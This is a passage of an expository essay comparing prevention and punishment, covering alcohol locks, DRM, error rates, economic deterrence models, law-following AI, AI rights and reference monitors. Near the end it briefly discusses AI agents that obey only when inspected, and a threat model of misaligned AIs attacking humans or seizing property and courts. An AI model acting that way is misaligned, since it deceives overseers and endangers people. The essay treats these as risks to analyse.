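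Both methods prevent some harmless acts. Some drivers could safely exceed almost any speed limit. A fine deters a few of them, but a limiter stops them all, so it makes the rule's overbreadth worse. If the limiter malfunctions, it may add further mistakes. Rich is most concerned about sober people who are wrongly prevented from starting their cars, since they may be on their way to work or to a doctor. Blocking harmless speech also raises a problem under the American constitution. A court can usually correct a slightly overbroad law case by case, but a filter stops lawful speech before anyone hears it, which courts call a prior restraint and strongly disfavor.

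Punishment needs a large enforcement system. Rich cites testimony that police arrest about 1 percent of the drivers they stop at sobriety checkpoints, so they delay roughly 99 other people for each arrest. American police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. A first arrest could cost the driver over $10,000 in legal fees and other expenses, and a year in prison cost the public a little under $24,000. Prisoners also lose jobs, and their families lose income and sometimes break up. If a lock in every car prevented most drunk driving, most of this delay, expense and harm would disappear, along with the complaint that police put checkpoints in poor neighborhoods.

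The lock would instead have to test everyone, every time they drove. Today's court-ordered locks make drivers blow into a tube, which Rich considers a greater imposition than a sensor that works without their help. Whatever the method, somebody may want to keep the results, since a record of when a person drinks and drives would interest insurers and the police even if she never broke the law. The device could also contain a GPS tracker unrelated to the alcohol test.

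Inspection can be less intrusive than this. New Zealand's government runs a filter that checks requested web addresses against a list of sites showing child sexual abuse. According to Gavaghan, officials say the filter records blocked requests but stores nothing that identifies who made them. An independent group reviews changes to the list. But the campaign group InternetNZ worries that others will find new uses for the filter, and says film studios have already proposed using it against sites that share pirated films.

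Prison ruins a few lives, while a block usually inconveniences many people slightly. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the driver buckled up. The burden on each driver was small, but so many people resented it that Congress banned the requirement. In a 2010 survey that Rich cites, 1.8 percent of drivers said they had driven while impaired by alcohol in the previous month. An alcohol lock on every car would also restrict the other 98 percent.

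Some blocks restrict the people they are supposed to protect. In another of Rich's examples, the government requires email providers to stop any message containing a Social Security number, so that fraudsters cannot trick people into sending theirs. Rich thinks such a measure needs a stronger justification than one that restricts offenders, because the victims are less to blame.

### Copy protection and closed devices

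Universities used to post notices beside their photocopiers explaining how much of a book people could legally copy. The notices relied on readers' honesty and on the small chance that a publisher would sue. When the same book is an electronic file, the publisher can limit copying with a digital lock, which doesn't depend on readers being honest or fearing a lawsuit.

The lock works only if readers cannot remove it, and somebody eventually can on a computer that its owner fully controls. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 stops most readers from doing so by banning lock-breaking tools in the United States. Rich counts the ban as a form of near-perfect prevention, since most people cannot write the tools themselves.

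This *supporting restriction* extends well beyond illegal copying. A programmer who has never copied a film can break the law by distributing a program that unlocks one. A teacher may have the right to show students a short clip but be unable to extract it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, but an exemption only allows people to get past the lock themselves. It doesn't allow anyone to sell them the tool. Under copyright law alone, the teacher could have made the clip and defended it in court if the publisher objected.

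Manufacturers can also support a lock by keeping control of the device after they sell it. The internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls such products "tethered" because the maker stays connected to them and can change what they do. Gavaghan describes how Amazon used this power in 2009, when it remotely deleted several e-books from customers' Kindles during a dispute over the rights to them. Two high-school students lost texts they were studying for exams, and Amazon later apologized and paid $150,000 in compensation. With paper books, a shop could have stopped sales and offered refunds, but it could not have taken the books from customers' homes.

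By Steiner's measure, Amazon's customers lost a few books. The problem is larger by Pettit's measure, because the company could remove any book from any Kindle and its customers had only its assurance that it would not. A lawsuit for illegal copying can hurt one defendant far more than a lock hurts any reader. But the lock, the tamper ban and the closed device together restrict almost every reader, most of whom would never have copied anything illegally.

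### When harmful acts are rare

The number of harmless acts a block stops depends on how common harmful acts are and how accurate the check is. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests and its check is right 99 percent of the time for both harmful and harmless requests. If 100 of the requests are harmful, it stops 99 of them. It also stops 1 percent of the 9,900 harmless requests, which is another 99, so half of its refusals are mistakes.

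If only one of the 10,000 requests is harmful, the check will almost certainly stop it, but it will also stop about 100 harmless ones.

| | 100 harmful requests in 10,000 | 1 harmful request in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 | about 1 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 99 | about 100 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 50 percent | about 99 percent |

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful and *a* is the accuracy of the check, the share of refusals that are correct is

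*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)).

This equals one half when *a* = 1 − *h*. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the check must be 99.99 percent accurate for half of its refusals to be right. Murder makes up a far smaller share of everyday acts, so a system that checked every act for murder would have to be even more accurate to avoid stopping mostly innocent people.

A police force using the same check would make fewer mistakes because it would examine fewer requests. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests are harmful and officers examine 200 at random. The sample will contain about two harmful requests, and officers will probably catch both. They will also wrongly suspect about two harmless people, whom a later hearing may clear. The other 98 harmful requests will go ahead, unless the threat of being caught has deterred some of the people making them.

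The harm done by each mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. If every wrongly refused person loses ten minutes, the 99 people refused by mistake in the first example lose 16.5 hours in total, which is less than one innocent person loses by spending a day in a cell. That is ten minutes of innocent people's time for every harmful act prevented. When only one request is harmful, innocent people lose nearly 17 hours to prevent it. Most people would accept this to stop a killing, but probably not to stop someone copying a song.

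Rich relies on this difference between mistakes when he recommends setting an alcohol lock slightly below the legal limit. The lock would stop some drivers who were within the law. This reverses the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to be convicted. Rich defends the reversal because a driver whose car will not start does not go to prison or get a criminal record as a result.

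His figures also show why drunk driving is a good candidate for blocking. In a 2007 roadside survey, 2.2 percent of drivers on weekend nights were over the limit. Among 10,000 such drivers, a 99 percent accurate lock would stop about 218 of the 220 who were over the limit and 98 who were not, so fewer than a third of the drivers it stopped would be stopped by mistake. A good sensor would do better still, because most of its errors would involve people close to the limit, who are already somewhat impaired. The law defines the offense by a measurement, which let the developers aim for a margin of error so small that a lock set at 0.0797 would catch everyone at or above the legal limit of 0.08.

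### Emergencies and overrides

In *Police v Coll*, a New Zealand case that Gavaghan describes, a man faced charges of drunk and dangerous driving after he rushed a badly bleeding friend to hospital. The court accepted that necessity excused him. An alcohol lock on his car would have prevented the trip. A lock could also trap a woman who has been drinking at home, with no plan to drive, if a man attacks her and her car is her only way to escape. A law against drunk driving lets both of them drive and explain why afterwards to someone with time to hear the evidence.

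The usual remedy is an *override*. Gavaghan suggests one for both alcohol locks and speed limiters, with the kind of police alert that Cheng proposed. The alert would bring help to the woman fleeing an attacker. Rich finds an override unsatisfactory for alcohol locks. A sober driver with a faulty sensor would have to persuade officers that she was sober, which might be worse than waiting for a repair. Rich also expects drivers to overuse the override, because they would often be drunk when deciding whether they faced a real emergency.

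He adds that a lock without exceptions might do some good. A man whose wife is about to give birth would have a reason to stay sober, since he could not drive her to hospital after a few drinks. This argument works only for emergencies that people can foresee. The woman could not have known that she would need to escape, and it would be unreasonable to expect her never to drink at home in case somebody attacked her.

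How often such emergencies happen is an empirical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Rich thinks they are extremely rare. Gavaghan suspects that people can more easily picture themselves trapped by a lock than causing a crash without one. But designers also overlook emergencies. A designer who is thinking about theft, for example, is unlikely to include an override for a flood. The law professor Ian Kerr first came across supermarket trolleys with locking wheels shortly after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and he wondered what would have happened to people there who needed to take trolleys if the wheels had locked.

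An override also turns a block into a way of detecting offenders. Suppose anyone can switch off the alcohol lock by pressing a button that calls the police. In Carter and Kramer's terms, a drunk driver gets back the option of driving and loses only the combination of driving and going unnoticed. Like a camera that catches every drunk driver, the lock now restrains only people who fear being caught. An override therefore makes a block narrower, but it lets through drivers who do not care about the police. Gavaghan notes that some joyriders race stolen cars with the alarm sounding.

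Appeals leave the block in place and deal with mistakes afterwards. A hearing before each refusal would make an alcohol lock useless, so Rich proposes a later hearing where a wrongly blocked driver could claim a remedy. This would do little for the man with the bleeding friend, but it could compensate people for lost time and expose faulty devices. The hearing also requires the lock to record its measurements, which insurers and the police would like to see, so protecting people from mistaken refusals can mean watching them more closely.

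### Laws that people changed by breaking them

Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards, and civil-rights activists sat at lunch counters where owners refused to serve them. Rich observes that breaking the law can be essential to such a protest's message. Lawbreaking can also bring a bad law before a court. Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions for breaking Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Texas lost its ban on flag burning after convicting one man under it, and its ban on gay sex after convicting two.

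Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares this process with evolution. Small deviations in DNA give a species the variation it needs to adapt, and small deviations from legal rules help a legal system develop. If technology prevents every deviation, legislators and judges may never learn that a rule has become unfair. The comparison is useful but loose, since most lawbreaking doesn't test a new idea. Courts learn nothing new when a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, for example. The argument therefore supports leaving people able to break laws whose justice is in doubt, but gives little reason to protect the ability to break every law.

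A "right to break the law" makes sense if it means that the state must leave an act possible, even though it may punish people for the act afterwards. People might have such a right, although Rich reports that American courts recognize no right to commit crimes. The right would have guaranteed that the Lovings could marry, come home and force a court to decide whether the law was just, though the state could still have arrested them.

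The legal scholar Christina Mulligan warns against confusing objections to a law with objections to the technology that enforces it. On this view, the problem in Virginia was the ban, and the remedy was to repeal it. Rich disagrees, because a block may lead people to comply with a rule without considering whether it deserves their obedience. Citizens also tolerate some laws only because they expect patchy enforcement, and a block prevents the arrests and trials that might prompt them to object. Mulligan's distinction works best for laws that people already recognize as unjust. Few people can tell which accepted laws their grandchildren will find shameful, and the chance to disobey matters most for those laws.

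Still, people can challenge a law without breaking it. Clerks in many American states used to refuse marriage licenses to same-sex couples. The refusals worked much like a block, because two people cannot create a legal marriage on their own. Couples sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor. A block can therefore leave room for legal change, as long as people know what stopped them and a court will hear their case.

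Gavaghan therefore makes visibility one of his tests for good blocking. New Zealand's web filter partly passes, because anyone who requests a banned site sees a page explaining that the filter has blocked the request. If the page said only that the site was unavailable, users would have no reason to appeal. Park benches often fail the test. An armrest in the middle of a bench stops homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by don't notice that it does this.

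The critic Evgeny Morozov has asked how American history would have gone if a barrier had physically kept Rosa Parks out of the white section of the bus. Gavaghan thinks Morozov underestimates human ingenuity, and points out that people quickly sabotaged steel spikes that kept rough sleepers away from a London building. But sabotage works only if the block is weak enough to break. An opponent of the Sysop's rules could complain about them but never break them, so nobody would find out by trying it whether a forbidden act was harmless.

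### When each method is the narrower

Blocking interferes less with people's lives when a device can detect the forbidden act itself, without judging intentions or preventing earlier steps. It also interferes less when harmful attempts are common among the people it checks, or when a mistaken refusal does them little harm. Concrete barriers along a bridge meet most of these conditions. They keep cars off the pavement, collect no information, and hinder hardly anyone with a good reason to drive there. An alcohol lock comes close if it keeps few records and lets people drive away from danger. Blocking can also spare people arrest and prison where the alternative is harsh or unfair policing.

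Punishment interferes less when the same act is harmful in one setting and valuable in another, and someone has to hear the reasons for it to tell which it is. Copying, for example, has many lawful uses, so suing someone who sells pirated films leaves other people freer than putting a lock on every film. Punishment also interferes less when harmful acts are so rare that a check would stop mostly innocent people, or when a block would require closed devices and the inspection of everything people do. Where many citizens think a law is unjust, punishment at least lets them break it openly and argue about it in court.

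These comparisons assume that one method replaces the other, which may not happen. Rich expects some drunk drivers to defeat an alcohol lock and others to switch to drugs that it cannot detect, so drunk driving would have to remain a crime and police would still have to look for it. He recommends that police give up checkpoints and concentrate on the most determined offenders. If they kept the checkpoints, sober drivers would have to pass one test to start the car and might have to pass another at a checkpoint.

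## Economic models of when to prevent and when to punish

Police checkpoints and alcohol locks both cost money, so a government has to decide how much to spend on each. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1960s by treating an offender as someone who compares what he could gain with what he could lose. Their models give a way to calculate when preventing an act costs society less than punishing it, but they leave out most of what concerns Brownsword, such as whether people obey out of respect for one another.

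### Becker's model of the offender

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) argued that criminals may want the same things as everyone else and differ only in the costs and benefits they face. In his model, a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time.

Let *Y* be what he gets from the offense, including any pleasure he takes in it, and let *p* be the probability that a court convicts him. The punishment, *f*, is in money. For a prison term, it covers lost earnings and the value he puts on his freedom. He ends up with *Y* − *f* if convicted and *Y* if not, so on average he gets

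*p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*.

A person with no better alternative offends when the gain, *Y*, is greater than *pf*, the chance of punishment times its size.

Suppose an act gains the offender $100 and costs other people $1,000, and courts punish one such offense in ten. A fine of $1,000 gives him an expected loss of $100, which equals his gain, so deterring him takes a larger fine. Now suppose he owns only $500. A court can collect no more than that, however large the fine, so he expects to lose $50 and goes ahead. The police could still deter him by catching more than one offense in five. If he owned less than $100, no fine would deter him even if the police caught him every time.

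Becker also allowed for people's attitudes to risk by replacing each sum of money with its utility, the value the person places on it. People with experience of the courts commonly say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Doubling the chance of conviction and halving the fine leaves *pf* unchanged, so if that change deters more people, Becker showed, offenders must on balance like taking risks. Robinson and Darley found that many offenders don't know the penalties, which suggests a simpler explanation, that people may notice arrests more than sentences.

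Catching more offenders costs money, so Becker did not assume that a government should prevent every crime. He wrote society's total loss as

*L* = *D* + *C* + *bpfO*,

where *O* is the number of offenses, *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and *C* is the cost of police and courts. The last term is the cost of the punishments themselves. The multiplier *b* is about zero for a fine, which only moves money from one person to others. It is more than one for prison, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. A government that makes *L* as small as possible will usually leave some crimes unpunished, since catching the last few offenders would cost more than it saved.

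The formula also implies that a government can spend less on police by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Catching one offender in 100 and fining him just over $10,000 deters a risk-neutral person as well as catching one in ten and fining him just over $1,000. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. He noted that juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very severe. The method also fails to deter anyone who doesn't have $10,000, and catching even fewer offenders would require a larger fine, which more people would be unable to pay.

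### What a block costs and saves

Suppose a town could prevent the same $1,000 offense by fitting a device to the property of 1,000 people, 20 of whom would otherwise commit it once. The device would prevent $20,000 of harm, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $20 a person. Becker's method lowers that limit because it counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society. The 20 offenders would lose $2,000 in total, which reduces the net benefit to $18,000, or $18 a person.

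If the device also blocks 40 harmless acts worth $150 each, this *over-blocking* adds $6,000 to the cost. Even at $15 per person, the total is then $21,000, and the device is no longer worth buying.

In general, if a block covers *N* people at a cost of *c* each, prevents *n* offenses that each do net harm *h*, and stops *m* worthwhile acts worth *v* each, it pays when

*nh* > *Nc* + *mv*.

Blocking everybody is therefore expensive when offenders are rare. If only two of the 1,000 people would have offended, the device is worth at most $2 per person. But if each of 20 offenses did $100,000 of harm, it would be worth up to $2,000 per person, minus the value of any worthwhile acts it stopped.

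These calculations compare the device with doing nothing. If all 20 offenders could pay a fine of $1,100 and the police caught one in ten, the threat would deter all of them. The device would then prevent no further harm, and the town would gain only what it saved on police. The case for blocking in this example depends on offenders who can't pay the fine, like the man with $500.

A fine also lets people decide whether an act is worth the expected fine. If the town sets the fine at $10,000, which is the $1,000 of harm divided by the chance of punishment, the expected fine equals the harm. Anyone who gains more than $1,000 from the act will go ahead, and the town doesn't need to know who those people are. On this view, the golfers at Westways who treated the fine as a price did nothing wrong and the club's mistake was to set it too low, though few people would apply the same reasoning to assault.

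### Shavell's conditions

The legal economist Steven Shavell extended this approach to the choice between kinds of law. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which enforcement happens and who carries it out. His later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), follows the same outline and distinguishes three stages. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution before anyone attempts it, a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers penalizes a dangerous act whether or not there is a fire, and a lawsuit after an accident penalizes the harm. Of these, only the fence is *blocking*, but safety regulation can also block, as when inspectors refuse to let a restaurant open, and so can prison, which punishes a past crime and prevents further ones.

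*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety regulation and identifies four things that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each method costs to run.

When private parties know more than the government, it is usually better to wait and penalize people afterwards. Officials may have no idea how likely it is that someone will step on a particular live wire, but they can make its owner pay if someone does. If they can't tell which gun owners will threaten people, Shavell suggests it may be best to punish those who brandish a gun instead of stopping everyone from carrying one. The opposite is true if the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not. Users who see no danger have no reason to fear a penalty for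 causing harm, so a ban will work better than a threat. Because the government could also tell users about the danger, this argument for a ban applies only where the information is hard or expensive to communicate.

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A power company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it could never lose more than it owned. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others, so he may not buy it.

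An offender's poverty does not always justify a block, though, because a penalty imposed before any harm occurs can be smaller and still deter him. Shavell imagines an act that brings a benefit of $50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the state punishes the person only after harm occurs, he must have at least $500 to lose for the penalty to deter him. If he is sure to be penalized for the act itself, he needs only about $50. The earlier penalty works if the authorities can see the act and judge how dangerous it is. Shavell thinks they can do so with a missing sprinkler system, but much less easily with the amount of wood a hotel keeps in its basement.

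Prevention becomes more attractive when offenders are hard to catch, especially if it is cheap. Fencing a reservoir may cost far less than posting guards around it to look for polluters. Shavell says it would be absurdly expensive to put a police officer in every car to stop the driver from speeding or making an illegal turn. A speed limiter now does part of that job for much less, so his reasoning can come to favor prevention over punishment as costs fall, even if drivers behave the same way.

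Very large harms strengthen the case for blocking an act mainly because the proper penalty is more likely to exceed everything the offender owns, and because the harm is greater each time the threat of punishment fails. A fine that deters a man from doing $1,000 of damage for a gain of $100 will also deter him from doing $1 million of damage for the same gain, as long as he can pay it.

Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows this pattern, though he admits that much of his account is conjecture. Car thieves usually have little money and escape punishment, so fines alone would hardly deter them, which is why the state uses prison. Lawsuits suit ordinary accidents because the victim generally knows who caused the injury and that person can often pay. He guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every dangerous act, including those that hurt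 nobody.

### Combining a minimum standard with liability

A government can also use both methods. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supposed that each business can spend money on safety, and that more spending makes an accident less likely. An accident would do harm *h*, which differs between businesses. Each business knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across all of them. If *x* is what a business spends and *a*(*x*) is the resulting chance of an accident, the best amount for society is the one that minimizes

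*x* + *a*(*x*)*h*.

A business that fears only lawsuits instead minimizes

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that somebody sues after an accident and *y* is what the business owns. It spends too little if *q* is below 1 or if *y* is less than *h*. The regulator can require every business to spend the same amount before it may operate. That works on a business with no assets, but it makes the safest ones spend too much and allows the most dangerous to spend too little.

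In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best single requirement is $86.12 per business. Whether this requirement works better than the threat of lawsuits depends on how strong that threat is.

| Assets of each business | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better single method | Best requirement alongside lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90 percent | Lawsuits | $70 |
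| $70,000 | 65 percent | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50 percent | Requirement | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, it is best to use both methods and set a lower requirement than regulation alone would need. The threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous businesses to spend more than the required minimum, so the regulator can demand less of the safe ones. In the last case, the threat is so weak that it adds nothing.

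The same reasoning could support combining a mild block with punishment. A government could limit every car to 90 miles per hour and leave speeding below that to the police. This would stop the most extreme speeders without holding back the father on his way to hospital, but children outside a school would still depend mainly on drivers' fear of a fine for protection.

Shavell's model assumes that courts will collect whatever an offender owes and can pay. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer (2020) consider a polluter who can use bribes, force or clever lawyers to make a court underestimate the damage. Damages then deter too little even though the polluter is rich, just as they do when an offender is too poor to pay. Giving landowners the right to refuse the pollution can work better if there are few of them and they can bargain with the polluter. With many landowners, bargaining may fail, and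 the right then prevents pollution that was worth allowing.

### AI agents built to obey the law

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, could be hard to deter for either reason. Today it owns nothing that a court could take. Holding the company or person that runs it liable may be enough to deter small harms, but the damages for a large one could exceed everything they own.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes, and such agents could increasingly perform the same acts. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that complies with a defined set of laws, interprets them by legal methods and treats them as applying to it as they would to a person. It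 would obey them even if the person it worked for did not want it to.

Such an agent acts as a block on users who ask for help with fraud. But its designers try to give the agent itself a motive to obey, which is closer to Pugh's revised version of the Ludovico technique.

The proposal matters most where the user is powerful. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should not entrust AI agents with public power until someone has verified that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders. A leader who replaced them with perfectly obedient software would no longer face such refusals, and courts might be too weak to punish the leader afterwards.

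The main objection is that designers may fail to produce the obedience they want. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the plan is technically feasible and what its legal basis is, under which agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a person. An agent that obeys only when it expects inspection could pass the same tests as one that always obeys. A speed limiter is much easier to test, because an inspector can press the accelerator and watch the speedometer, and being inspected should not change how the limiter works.

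Another reader of O'Keefe's essay objected that designers should encode what people want instead of laws. The reader argued that if obeying a law were a good idea in every case, an AI that followed people's wishes would obey it anyway. O'Keefe replied in *Law-Following AI 1* that the AI need not follow every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. The objection assumes that designers can identify what people want and build it in. If they can't, or if people want incompatible things, a published law at least gives everyone the same text to check the agent against.

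### AI agents with something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that, unless something changes, designers will fail to stop AIs with human-level abilities and long-term plans from pursuing goals that people do not share. They propose giving such AIs a reason to remain peaceful.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* treats the conflict as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

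| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs keep the peace | 40, 40 | 0, 60 |
| AIs attack | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If humans don't attack, the AIs get 60 by attacking and 40 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 10 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 10 each, although each would get 40 if neither attacked.

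Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period. Suppose that trade adds 30 to each side's payoff from peace. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace now gets 70 from keeping it too and 60 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the way trade tends to promote peace between countries. They propose these rights to protect people, whatever the effect on AI welfare. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety.

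With these payoffs, trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 10 instead of nothing. Each side therefore needs a reason to trust the other before trade can keep them at peace.

Property would also make AIs less judgment proof. A court could fine an AI that had savings, and the threat of a fine might deter it from crimes much larger than it could pay for. In Shavell's example, a person who is certain to be fined for a dangerous act can be deterred with only a tenth of the assets he would need if he were fined only after causing harm. An AI's savings might likewise be enough to deter it if the authorities could detect and penalize its preparations for a crime.

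The main objection to the proposal is that property gives an AI more to fight with as well as more to lose. It could spend its earnings on computing power, political influence or lawyers, like the polluter who corrupts the court. Its savings restrain it only while somebody can take them away. If it became strong enough to keep its own property and seize everyone else's, attacking might be worth far more than 60, while the gains from trade could shrink because it no longer needed human work. Trade would also have to give every powerful AI enough reason not to attack, since one aggressor may be enough to cause the harm, as Yudkowsky argued about the Sysop.

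If an AI agent makes a costly mistake in a client's accounts, the client can sue a company that has the money to pay, so it may be unnecessary to let AIs own property or to design them to obey the law. If an AI could overthrow the courts, no one could sanction it after it had succeeded. Owning property could help only by giving the AI a reason not to try, and obedience to law could help only if its designers had successfully built it in beforehand.

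## Which rules a computer system can enforce exactly

Computer scientists have proved that a program that watches other programs and stops them can enforce some kinds of rules exactly and others not at all, however fast it runs. The economic models leave out this limit and treat a block as something a government can buy if it is willing to pay enough. The proofs were meant for ordinary operating systems, but they also apply to Yudkowsky's Sysop, which enforces its rules by refusing requests.

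### A guard that checks every request

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Someone with a low clearance might write a program to read secret files, and the operating systems of the time could not reliably stop it because their designers had planned for accidents but not attacks. Every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building security around a *reference monitor*, a component that checks each attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do.

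The monitor must be protected from tampering, every request must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Without that complete analysis and testing, nobody could be sure that it met the first two requirements. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. The hardware stopped enforcing this limit during most of the operating system's own work, including work it did for users' programs. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would have covered this work, but the operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

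The Sysop would be a reference monitor for a whole society, and nobody could bypass it or tamper with it. But a superintelligence is too large to test completely, so its builders would have to trust it on other grounds. Gordon Worley's mindless version might be easier to test. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, give seL4, the small core of an operating system, as the best example of software that seems secure. It has a formal proof of security and survived a staged attack that no other software had withstood. But the proof assumes that the hardware matches its mathematical description.

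A reference monitor also depends on the system correctly identifying who is making each request. This would matter a great deal for the Sysop, which is allowed to upload a person at her own request but not at the request of an enemy impersonating her.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it checks each step before a program takes it and can only allow the step or halt the program. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

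Let σ be a run of a program, meaning the sequence of steps it takes, which may never end. Let σ[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of that run, and let *P*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. The rule must judge each run separately, so that a program obeys it if *P*(σ) is true of every run the program could have. A bad beginning must also stay bad. If τ is a finite run, and τσ is the same run continued by σ, then

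¬*P*(τ) ⇒ ¬*P*(τσ),

where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The program might stop at the end of τ, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right. Finally, every violation must show after a finite number of steps:

¬*P*(σ) ⇒ ¬*P*(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. When a run breaks such a rule, it does so at a specific step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

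"Never write to another program's memory" is a safety property, because the forbidden write is a single step and the monitor can halt the program before it. "Never send a message after reading this file" is also a safety property, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file.

"Every debt is eventually paid" is a *liveness* property, which means that any sequence of events so far can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. It is not a safety property because it is never definitely broken. However long a debtor has delayed, he may still pay tomorrow. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods, but if the seller does nothing, the monitor has no action to block.

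A deadline makes the breach definite, since a debt due on Friday is overdue on Saturday. The monitor still can't enforce payment, because it can't stop time from passing. If the deadline were counted in the program's own steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the count ran out, but that wouldn't pay the creditor.

A monitor also cannot exactly enforce rules about what an observer could infer, but for a different reason. Suppose a clinic's program must not reveal who has a certain disease, and it sends a patient the message "Your appointment is at 3 p.m." Whether that reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent to a healthy patient. If healthy patients always get morning appointments, anyone who sees the message can work out the diagnosis. The monitor can check only the run that happened, which doesn't include the message a healthy patient would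 have received.

The monitor could enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on all messages once the program has opened a medical record. That would keep the diagnosis secret, but patients would get no reminders. *Over-blocking* of this kind usually results from replacing a rule that a monitor can't enforce with one that it can. Schneider points out that, at the extreme, a rule could forbid every run.

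Even a safety property may be hard to write down. A ban on sending messages works only if the programmer has found every way a program can send one, and some may be deep in the system. The Sysop's rule against hurting people without their consent would need a list of all the ways to hurt someone.

### Monitors that hold back or change steps

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt a program. In *Edit automata*, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker introduced monitors, called edit automata, that can end a program, suppress some of its steps, or insert steps of their own. They later proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties.

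The monitor responds to the program as if its steps had taken effect, but holds them back until the whole sequence is acceptable, and then releases them together. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. In the seller's case, the monitor could hold the customer's payment and a digital film until it had received both, so a seller who never sent the film would not get the payment.

This works for rules under which a run that never ends is acceptable exactly when it keeps coming back to an acceptable state:

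*P*(σ) is true if and only if *P*(σ[..*i*]) is true for infinitely many *i*.

A single sale meets this condition, but an economy of debts does not. If Ann borrows, then Ben borrows, then Ann repays, then Cara borrows, then Ben repays, and so on without end, everyone repays, but after the first loan somebody always owes something. A monitor that waited until no debts remained before releasing any steps would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues show this with programs that open and close resources such as files. Edit automata cannot in general enforce the rule that a program must eventually close whatever it opens, although they can if there is only one resource.

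The monitor also can't simulate every action. It can't hold back an email, report it as sent, and then use the reply to determine whether it should go out, because no reply will come unless the email is really sent. It also can't insert a payment from an account that it has no key to or that has no money in it.

Another approach is to rewrite programs before they run, though even this can't enforce every rule. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) describes a system whose administrators want to hide a secret file's existence. A monitor that only halts programs can't enforce this rule, because whether a program reacted to the file depends on what it would have done if the file weren't there. But the system can rewrite each program so that any list of files it requests leaves out the secret one. Programs that would have ignored the file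 behave as before, the others can no longer react to it, and nobody has to find out which are which. Dank's proposal for making Martha's stolen flowers harmless works in much the same way.

### Why no test can clear every program

Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to prevent a sealed community in which a ruler tortures minds he has created. The simplest rule would be "run no program that torments a mind", enforced by a test that each program must pass before it runs.

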